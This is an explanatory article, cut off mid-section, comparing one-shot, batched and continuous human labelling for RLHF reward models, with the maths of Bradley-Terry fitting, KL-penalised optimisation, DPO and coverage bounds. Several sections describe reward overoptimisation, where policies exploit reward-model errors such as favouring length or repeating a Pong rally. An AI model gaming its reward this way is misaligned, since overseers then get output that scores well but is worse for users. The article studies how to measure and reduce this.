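# Repeated rounds of human feedback in training reward models for text generation

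## How human comparisons train a text generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best one. A second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. Developers use the method mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is useful or a joke is funny. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning.

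A language model changes as it trains, so its responses become less and less like the ones people judged at the start. Because human judgements cost money, a developer has to decide whether to buy them all at the beginning or keep buying them during training.

### From a choice to a score

One prompt from the experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) quotes a remark that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and melons, and asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive. Sampled several times, the language model gives different answers, including "positive" and "Neutral." If a labeller, a person who compares responses, sees these two and picks "positive", that choice is one comparison, the unit in which researchers count labels. It records only which response the labeller preferred. Both may be right or both wrong, as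 Lambert notes in a chapter on preference data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons because they found people much more consistent at choosing between two things than at scoring either one.

Thousands of such choices go into fitting a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. Engineers usually build it from a copy of a language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ is then

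P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts a gap in score into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their points. They also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious, while in the plain formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens.

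Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that labellers really made come out as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is

loss(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

with the average running over all comparisons. If the reward model already puts "positive" one point above "Neutral.", the labeller's choice of "positive" adds a loss of 0.31 and changes the scores a little. The opposite choice would have added 1.31 and pulled on the scores 2.7 times as hard. With more than two options the same idea holds: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four responses at a time, and took the probability of each to be its e^r divided by the sum of all four.

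The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero or scale. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. More importantly, the comparisons constrain the scores only for responses like those the labellers saw, so scores for any other kind of response are extrapolations.

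### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model is trained, it can score responses without the labellers. The language model is now called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing a response to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes the reward model as a proxy for human feedback that would cost too much to collect on every response. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million of its own responses, but their largest sets of human labels held 60,000 comparisons.

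Chasing the score alone ends badly, because the policy drifts towards responses on which the reward model is wrong in the policy's favour (researchers call the result overoptimisation). The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model ρ:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, ρ).

Here π is the policy, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL(π, ρ) is the KL divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) over those same responses, measured in nats. At 10 nats, the divergence Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one of their tasks, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. β sets the penalty per nat.

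This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

The best policy is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted according to its score. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it becomes 22,000 times as likely, and a one-point error in the reward model's score distorts the odds by the same factor.

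Real training runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after 2 million responses in a test where they knew the true reward function, though longer training largely closed it. Asghari and colleagues use a different penalty, which measures the distance from a moving average of the policy's weights, so the formula does not describe their final policies.

### Rounds, and three ways to schedule them

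In each round, the developer samples responses from the current policy, has labellers compare them, retrains the reward model, and then retrains the policy. One-shot labelling has a single round, and labellers make all the comparisons before policy training, on responses from the starting model or another fixed source. With batched rounds, the developer repeats the cycle with a large batch of comparisons each time and keeps the reward model frozen while the policy trains. With continuous labelling, labellers keep making comparisons during policy training, and the developer updates the reward model many times within a single run.

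Asghari and colleagues compared one-shot, batched and continuous versions. The one-shot version collects every comparison on the starting model's responses. The batched version stops after every 25,600 comparisons and retrains both networks from their initial weights on everything collected so far, so a budget of 200,000 comparisons allows about eight rounds. The continuous version updates both networks after every 64 comparisons, or about 3,100 times on the same budget.

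In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a coarser continuous schedule. They trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. They also front-loaded the labels, so that three quarters of the comparisons due after policy training began had to be collected by its halfway point.

The terminology is inconsistent. One-shot labelling is usually called "offline" and continuous labelling "online", but *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats "iterated" and "online" RLHF as the same thing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses "iterated" for repeated rounds of retraining reward models on updated feedback and then optimising the policy again. "On-policy" strictly means sampled from the current policy, but Lambert notes that buyers of preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

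In reinforcement learning, training a policy against a frozen reward model counts as "online" because the policy learns from its own new responses. The term can mislead, since no person has judged those responses. However many the policy writes, their scores all derive from the same human comparisons used to train the reward model.

Only new comparisons can correct the reward model's scores, so retraining the policy against an unchanged reward model is not a new round. The optimum above depends only on ρ, r and β, so a longer run brings the policy closer to the same optimum, which still reflects the reward model's errors. Starting again from the trained policy does not remove them either. If the first run reached its optimum and the developer now measures the penalty from there, the second optimum is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp( 2r(x, y)/β ), the same result as halving β in the first run.

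### What it means to save labels

Label efficiency is how few comparisons a method needs to reach a given quality. The usual measure of quality is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained policy's response to a fixed baseline's on prompts kept out of training. If methods A and B need n_A and n_B comparisons to reach the same win rate, A is n_B / n_A times as label-efficient as B.

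Asghari and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers, and measured win rate as this model's average probability of preferring the trained policy's responses across 1,000 prompts. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match one-shot labelling with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. That method also chose which responses to compare by how informative the label was expected to be (query selection), so the labelling schedule alone does not account for the gain. The size of the gain also depends on the win rate at which the methods are compared, and it cannot be calculated if one method's win rate levels off below that point.

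A fair test of labelling schedules gives each schedule the same number of labels. If a developer labels 10,000 pairs, trains a policy, labels 10,000 more pairs from the new policy and trains again, the second policy will probably be better than the first. But 20,000 pairs from the starting model might have worked just as well, and without testing that, the developer cannot tell whether the improvement came from fresh data or from more data. Ziegler and colleagues ran this control, with 60,000 labels on each side. Label totals from different papers are harder to compare, because a choice among four responses can carry up to two bits of information and a choice between two at most one. The label counts of Ziegler and colleagues also include comparisons used to check progress and measure agreement between labellers.

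Repeated rounds of feedback also take more computing if each round retrains from scratch on all the data so far, as in the batched version of Asghari and colleagues. Eight equal rounds then involve 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches' worth of training, four and a half times the 8 involved in one-shot labelling. Asghari and colleagues call such frequent retraining "computationally onerous" and therefore update in small steps instead. How much the extra compute matters depends on prices. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues put one Atari run at about $25 of computing and $36 of labour, the latter for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage, so the two costs were comparable.

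Schedules also differ in how much calendar time they take. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries for about $500,000. A developer who wants each delivery to cover responses from a policy trained on the previous one has only days to retrain. In the continuous system of Ziegler and colleagues, policy training instead paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A schedule that needs fewer labels can still take more computing or more weeks, so a developer can't choose between schedules by the number of comparisons alone.

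### From Atari to text

Christiano and colleagues developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Their labellers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Labelling continued while the policy and the reward model were being trained, so the modern form of the method began with continuous labelling. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

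Christiano and colleagues then tested what happened when every comparison came from the beginning of training. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and kept repeating the same rally. The researchers attributed this to the agent's changing behaviour. As it improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre play. They concluded that, in general, people need to keep giving feedback during training.

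The labels in this test came from a program with access to the true reward, and their number was fixed for each task, so neither careless labelling nor fewer labels can explain the failure. It is less clear how far this result applies to text. The game-playing agents started from random weights, and their early clips showed little competent play. A language model has been trained on a large amount of text before the first comparison, and its first responses may already resemble those of a good policy. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text with a version of GPT-2, and the value of fresh labels varied with the task.

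## The case for repeated rounds of labelling

Christiano and colleagues suggested that early labels failed in Atari because the agent's behaviour changed during training. The same reasoning applies to text. A reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, and optimisation moves the policy away from those responses and towards ones that the reward model scores too high. Labellers who compare the new policy's responses are therefore often judging the ones that the reward model overrates. A comparison made after some training should therefore correct more of the reward model's errors than another comparison of the starting model's responses would.

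The conclusion needs every premise, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Why optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model can predict held-out human choices well and still fail when used to train a policy, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the comparisons it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the responses that labellers saw, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, because the starting model never wrote answers so long that extra length stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

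Such mistakes matter more after training than before. If the reward model overrates a response by e points, the best policy's odds of producing it rather than a correctly scored response are exp(e/β) times what they should be. Underrated responses become rarer in the same way. Errors that cancel out over the starting model's responses therefore no longer cancel over the trained policy's, because training has shifted the policy towards overrated responses.

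Policies also move far enough from the starting model during training for this to matter. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites a divergence of more than 25 nats in 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, compared with the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one task.

### How overoptimisation was first measured

To measure the damage, researchers need a true reward they can look up for any response, which is expensive to get from human labellers. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used a simulated labeller, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that always picked the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models. As a GPT-3 model moved further from its starting point, the simulated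 labeller's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls from there. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, the formula was R(d) = d · (a − b · d). Gao and colleagues settled on this second formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

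Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The curve alone does not prove that distribution shift causes the fall. Part of any reward model's error is noise, so training a policy to score highly partly favours responses whose scores were raised by noise. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the noise is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, true reward should rise more slowly than the score but never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training data. They did not test this by labelling the trained policy's responses and repeating the training.

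They calculated what repeated rounds would achieve, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would then add b · d · log k to the true reward. Two rounds would add 0.69 · b · d, and four would add twice that. The term with a, which they link to plain noise, would not change.

This calculation is weaker support for repeated rounds than it looks. If a and b stayed constant, each round could raise the reward as much as the first did, and the highest reachable reward would grow in proportion to k without limit. Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. The constants also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Keeping them fixed may require a full new batch of labels every round, in which case four rounds would use four times the labels and the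 formula would show no saving.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to such methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). With GPT-4's judgements standing in for true reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

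*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports the test that was missing in 2022. Its experiments ran four rounds with a simulated labeller, a policy of 410 million parameters and preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. Past a divergence of about 200 nats, the first round's policy collapsed to negative true scores, while the fourth round's policies stayed positive. In every round, the reward model's scores agreed best with the simulated labeller's when the policy's responses resembled the labelled ones, and agreed less as the responses became less similar. This is direct evidence for the first premise. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

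One arm of this experiment also comes close to testing the conclusion. The researchers trained each reward model only on the newest batch, so the fourth had no more training labels than the first, and they restarted the policy from the starting model each time. The fourth round still did much better than the first, so comparisons of a trained policy's responses were more useful per label in the training set. But the researchers needed three earlier batches to get that policy, and the main comparisons do not include a run that collected all four batches' worth of labels in one round.

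### An example with three types of response

Suppose a model can give only three types of response, A, B and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C +2 when its true reward is −2. The penalty β is 0.5, and each policy below follows exactly from the formula for the best policy.

| | True reward | Reward model's score | Starting model | Policy after round one | Policy once C is corrected |
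|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | under 0.0001 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

In the first round the policy learns to write more of B, which is good, but it also writes C 20 times as often as before. The reward model's average score rises from 0.21 to 0.91, while the true average falls from 0.17 to 0.11. A developer who watched only the score would think training had gone well.

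The developer now buys 200 more comparisons. If both responses in each pair come from the trained policy, about 64 pairs will compare C with another type. Labellers who choose according to the true rewards will reject C in about 59 of these, whereas the reward model predicted about 14 rejections. This large gap lowers C's score sharply. If the 200 pairs had come from the starting model, only about 4 would have compared C with another type, and collecting 64 such pairs would have taken about 3,200 comparisons. Once C has its correct score, retraining brings true reward to 0.64.

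The example assumes that all C responses are alike, so that labels on some of them correct the score of all. A real reward model has to generalise from the bad responses that labellers saw to similar ones, and may do so poorly. The example also assumes that 64 labels are enough to bring C's score to exactly −2. Finally, it assumes that the reward model misjudges C to begin with, although even 4 comparisons provide some evidence, since C would most likely lose at least 3 of them. A reward model that held a separate score for each type would rarely be so wrong, but a neural network that scores C by its similarity to other responses might be.

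The advantage of fresh labels also shrinks if the developer optimises the policy less. With β at 2, the first policy writes C only 2.4% of the time and true reward rises to 0.23. About 9 of 200 new comparisons would then pair C with another type, compared with the same 4 from the starting model.

Old labels remain useful too. After the correction, the policy produces C less than once in 10,000 responses, so a third batch of comparisons would almost certainly contain no C. A reward model trained on that batch alone could make the old mistake again. In the four-round experiments, training on all the batches together gave the best results, though this may be because the combined data had more labels.

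### Comparisons between better responses

Later comparisons would have a second advantage even if the reward model made no large mistakes, because more of them compare two B responses. If B responses vary in quality, the policy can improve further only by learning which are best. About 7 of 200 pairs from the starting model compare two B responses, while about 81 of 200 from the corrected policy do.

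Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were badly calibrated among high-scoring responses and attributed this to a lack of data there. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, this is why they turned to repeated rounds. A starting model seldom writes high-scoring responses, so comparisons between its answers mostly teach the reward model to tell poor answers from fair ones.

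Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller's choice between two responses gives the most information about the gap in their scores when that gap is small. But this holds only as long as labellers can tell the responses apart, which gets harder as the responses improve.

### What coverage theory guarantees

The argument so far depends on what the labelled responses happen to include. Theorists call this coverage: how well the labelled responses represent those that a good policy would produce. Xiong and colleagues give it a precise form. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, φ(x, y), and that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison then tests the weights along one direction, the difference between the two responses' features. Adding up these directions gives a matrix

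Σ = λI + Σᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ′)(φᵢ − φᵢ′)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all comparisons and λ is a small constant. The remaining uncertainty about any difference v is ‖v‖ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), which is small if many comparisons tested that direction.

In the three-type example, the features record only the type. If we leave out λ, the uncertainty about the difference between C and A is 0.50 after 200 comparisons from the starting model and 0.15 after 200 from the trained policy.

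For a fixed set of comparisons, Xiong and colleagues prove that a cautious learner, one that marks down policies whose rewards are uncertain, produces a policy π̂ satisfying

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2c · ‖ E[φ(x, π)] − ν ‖

for every policy π in the class they consider, with high probability. Here J is the true reward minus the KL penalty, ν is a reference point that is usually the starting model's average features, and c grows with the number of features. In words, the learner does nearly as well as any policy that differs from the starting model only in ways the comparisons have tested. If the best policy differs in some untested way, the right-hand side is large and the guarantee is worth little. Language models can write so many different responses that no fixed set of comparisons tests every direction.

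Xiong and colleagues then let the learner collect labels in batches. After each batch, it refits the reward model on all the data so far, computes the best policy, and compares that policy's responses with those of a second policy. If the original data already have good coverage, the second policy can be the starting model. The bound then depends on the uncertainty left by the old and new labels together. Xiong and colleagues expect the new labels to reduce this uncertainty a great deal, because the intermediate policies approach the best one, but their final bound conservatively leaves out that reduction.

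Without good initial data, the second policy has to seek out responses about which the reward model is uncertain. For this version they prove that, with batches of

m = d / (γ²ε²)

comparisons, about d log d rounds are enough for at least one of the policies to come within roughly ε of the best. The total number of labels is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The constant γ equals 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B limits the size of the reward weights. No coverage by earlier data is necessary.

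Taken literally, the guarantee requires 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each, or 930,000 labels in all, for 10 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1. It also assumes that the learner explores deliberately, so it doesn't apply to most developers, who simply sample from their latest policy.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, supply a result for that simpler practice. They study DPO in rounds, with each batch sampled from the current policy and no added exploration. Their coverage number C is the factor by which the starting model, or a policy about as far from the target, can fall short in representing the variety of the target policy's responses. It equals 1 when the fit is perfect. Let R limit how far the target policy's parameters lie from the starting model's, and let ε be the error allowed in them. In the worst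 case, labels from the starting model alone must number at least on the order of

C / ε²,

while repeated rounds need about

R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger.

The first batch must contain about C comparisons. Training on it yields a policy closer to the target. That policy's responses have better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. As a rough example that ignores all constants, if R = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = e^10 (about 22,000), one-shot labelling would need 2.2 million comparisons, while repeated rounds would need about 100,000 in total, spread over five rounds.

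This result proves the argument's conclusion, but only in a simple setting. Kim and colleagues obtain the lower bound by constructing a starting model that is especially bad for one-shot labelling, which may work much better from an ordinary starting model. They also assume policies that are linear in features known from the start, whereas a neural network learns its features as it trains.

Labels that a developer plans entirely in advance also bring steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a best possible gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once M limits the gain, allowing more divergence only risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M by training reward models on comparisons from a simulated labeller with 70 billion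 parameters, then using them to select among responses from a fixed model. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M closely fitted the best achievable reward, though plain log M fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in labels raises √log M by 40%.

Aouad and colleagues do not show that repeated rounds escape this limit, because they trained no policies and left adaptive labelling to future work. Their theory also treats each response's reward as an independent random draw, so finding one good response does not help to find others. Repeated rounds can beat labelling in advance only if good responses resemble each other enough for the policy to move towards them.

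### Responses that the policy never writes

New comparisons can correct the reward model only about responses that the policy produces, and sampling from the current policy does not by itself lead to new kinds of response. Suppose the mistake in the three-type example is reversed, so that C is the best type, with a true reward of +2, but the reward model scores it at −2. After the first round, the policy produces C about once in 12,000 responses. The chance that 200 new comparisons include any C is about 3%, whereas 200 comparisons from the starting model would include about 4. True reward stays at 0.64, when it could have reached 0.91.

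So repeated rounds are good at finding overestimates but bad at finding underestimates, for which labels from the starting model are better. In the original example, the overestimate pushed quality below where it started, while the underestimate here only keeps the policy from improving as much as it could. The argument for fresh labels therefore still holds for a developer worried that the policy will get worse in training, but it gives much less reason to expect that plain rounds will find the best policy.

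Developers can add some variety to the responses. According to Xiong and colleagues, Bai and colleagues compared responses from different stages of training, and Meta's researchers varied the randomness of sampling for Llama 2. Both methods add responses that the latest policy would rarely write, but unlike deliberate exploration, neither is designed to find the most informative ones.

Exploration also has limits if it must begin with responses the starting model can write, because labellers can't prefer a response until it has appeared. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when a starting model almost never produces the best response, every learner may need about as many samples as the coverage number C, whether it collects labels once or in rounds. In the worst case, C grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

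### How few rounds might be enough

Each round takes time and computing, so it matters whether a few large batches can do nearly as well as constant updating. The clearest answers come from dueling bandits, a simplified problem in which a learner tries to find the best of K fixed options by repeatedly picking two and getting the result of a noisy comparison between them. The learner's regret is its total loss from comparing options other than the best one.

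*Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives bounds for a learner that must choose all the comparisons in a round before seeing any of that round's results. With T comparisons split into B rounds, both the upper and lower bounds on regret contain the factor T^(1/B), so no algorithm can avoid it. For 200,000 comparisons, the factor is 200,000 with one round, 447 with two, 21 with four and 4.6 with eight. Most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. With 12 rounds, which is about log T, the factor is below 3. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses on the order of log T rounds and nearly matches the best fully sequential methods over long runs, if one option beats each of the others more often than not.

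Several of these assumptions fail for language models. A bandit learner can show the labeller any option any number of times, but a developer can compare only the responses a policy generates, and will rarely see the same one twice. The bounds also grow with K, the number of options, so they are too large to be useful if every possible response counts as an option. Regret is also the wrong measure, because showing a labeller a bad response does no lasting harm and the developer cares about the final policy.

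Theories built on features avoid the first two problems but give very different numbers of rounds. Xiong and colleagues' guarantee requires about d log d rounds for d features, which is 36 for 10 features but around 9,100 for 1,000. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, plain sampling from the current policy takes on the order of log(R/ε) rounds. They reduce this to two rounds by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that spreads the comparisons evenly across the features. But computing that distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt over all its possible responses, which is infeasible for a language model. Another of their results may be easier to use. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, starting with a large batch, then shrinking the batches, and ending with a large one requires fewer labels than using equal batches.

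Xiong and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues and the Llama 2 team typically ran about one round a week, which allows roughly a dozen rounds in a few months. The bandit results suggest that a dozen rounds would be nearly enough, and that the thousands of updates in a continuous schedule should add little. However, those results don't account for how the policy changes between batches. A language model's policy can move many nats while training against a frozen reward model before anyone checks its responses, and smaller, more frequent updates give it less time to exploit each of the reward model's mistakes.

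## The case for labelling once

Repeated rounds are meant to add comparisons for the many responses the policy later writes that the first comparisons leave out. Supporters of one-shot labelling would rather cover such responses from the start. A comparison records which of two responses is better, and that stays true whichever model wrote them. If the labelled responses already include the kinds that a good policy would write, a reward model trained on them should score that policy's responses accurately, and labelling those responses as well would add little.

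Coverage theory supports labelling once. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, bound the error from a fixed set of comparisons by how well the responses in that set cover those of the best policy. The bound does not depend on which model wrote the responses or when. Under Kim and colleagues' bounds, repeated rounds have no proven advantage when the coverage number C is below R², where R limits how far the target policy lies from the starting model. In the earlier example, R is 10, so C would have to be below 100, but it is 22,000.

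### Practical advantages

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) object in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that alternating between training and labelling makes labellers wait while the system gathers new responses. If all the responses exist beforehand, many people can label them at the same time, and the developer can then tune the training without keeping labellers available. The developer can also check doubtful labels before training on them.

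A finished set of comparisons can serve many models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each of five public sets. If ten models share a set, each bears a tenth of the cost, which nearly offsets the more than tenfold saving of Asghari and colleagues' best method. This assumes that the shared labels suit all ten models equally well.

The complaint about waiting applies mainly to continuous labelling, because people can label any large batch in parallel. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing all comparisons in advance, but they accept that choosing each batch in light of the last is feasible. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) propose a method that does this in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers can reuse labels from repeated rounds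 too, although labels aimed at one policy's mistakes may be less useful for training another model.

### Learning directly from fixed comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula given earlier for the best policy π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy and the starting model ρ:

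r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss(π) = − average of log σ( β log[ π(chosen)/ρ(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected)/ρ(rejected) ] ).

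The score is now β log(π/ρ). Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is largest for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. At the start π equals ρ, so both scores are zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen.

DPO doesn't depend on how the responses were generated. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because another model can supply them. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reuse public comparisons, and their summarisation test used labels that earlier work had collected on a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. It preferred summaries from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model, 57%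 of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

This result is weak evidence about labelling schedules, because PPO's reward model was also trained on fixed comparisons. In a smaller but more informative test on film reviews, a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at each KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. Better labels could not have helped that PPO run, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. A developer whose policy falls short may therefore be wrong to blame old labels.

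DPO has not outperformed PPO in every comparison. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained both on the same fixed labels in six combinations of model and task, using a variant of PPO in one of them. Each method did better in three. In summarisation, DPO also got worse with longer training.

One weakness of DPO is that its loss covers only labelled responses. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the better response has become half as likely. The freed probability, 0.149, has gone to responses outside this comparison, which may be worse than both. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also notes that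 a fall in DPO's loss does not guarantee a rise in reward. A broad set of comparisons reduces this risk by leaving fewer kinds of response unjudged.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Generating responses costs far less than having people judge them. Scheid and colleagues use this to plan the whole set of labels before collecting any. They sample a large pool of responses from the starting model, describe each one by d numerical features, and calculate which pairs would reveal most about how those features affect reward. Formally, they pick the share w(b) of labels to spend on each feature difference b so as to minimise

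max over b of bᵀ V⁻¹ b, where V = Σ w(b) b bᵀ.

This is the largest squared uncertainty, as defined in the coverage section, of any pair in the pool. Its lowest possible value is d. Frank-Wolfe, a standard algorithm, comes close to that value without any labels, because the formula depends only on the pairs' features. Labellers then judge the chosen pairs, and the developer fits the reward model once.

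In the earlier example with three types of response, the starting model wrote type C only 1% of the time. The optimal plan splits 200 comparisons equally between A–B, A–C and B–C pairs. This reduces the uncertainty about the difference between C and A to 0.10, compared with 0.50 for random pairs from the starting model and 0.15 for random pairs from the trained policy. Finding a C response for each of the 133 pairs that include one would mean generating about 13,300 responses, but people would only have to judge the responses used in the 200 comparisons. The plan also works when the reward model underrates C, a mistake that plain rounds tend to miss.

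The guarantee concerns picking the best response to each prompt from the pool. With T labels, the loss in reward on the worst prompt is at most on the order of d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method of picking T pairs can guarantee a better order. Their proof appears to cover methods that use earlier answers to choose the next pair. If so, waiting for answers cannot improve the order of the worst-case loss for a fixed pool. But the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000, so one method could still do much better than another in practice.

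Two assumptions matter more than the constants. The first is that the features are known beforehand and determine reward through a weighted sum. If the features fail to distinguish C from A, the plan counts C as already covered and allocates no extra labels to it. The second is that the pool contains the relevant responses. A type that the starting model writes once in a million responses will probably be missing from a pool of 13,300, and a policy trained against the reward model can produce responses unlike any in the pool.

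Zhan and colleagues address the second problem by gathering varied responses. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the two policies whose average features differ most in a direction that earlier pairs have not tested. It samples one response from each, and labellers see the pairs only after the set is complete. The number of labels needed grows as d²/ε², where ε is the shortfall in reward the developer will accept. Xiong and colleagues' exploring learner, which worked in rounds, had the same dependence on d and ε, so in theory deliberate exploration does not need rounds. The same responses can also be reused for several reward functions if each is a weighted sum of the same features.

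However, finding those two policies requires searching over every policy under consideration, which nobody can do exactly for a language model. A developer can approximate the search by varying prompts, sampling settings or models, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to obtain good fixed data in advance by ordinary means.

### Reweighting old comparisons

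The methods above try to prepare for a policy that does not exist yet. Ackermann and colleagues instead wait until the policy has moved, then retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights. A comparison of y with y′ gets the weight

w = [ π(y|x) · π(y′|x) ] / [ ρ(y|x) · ρ(y′|x) ],

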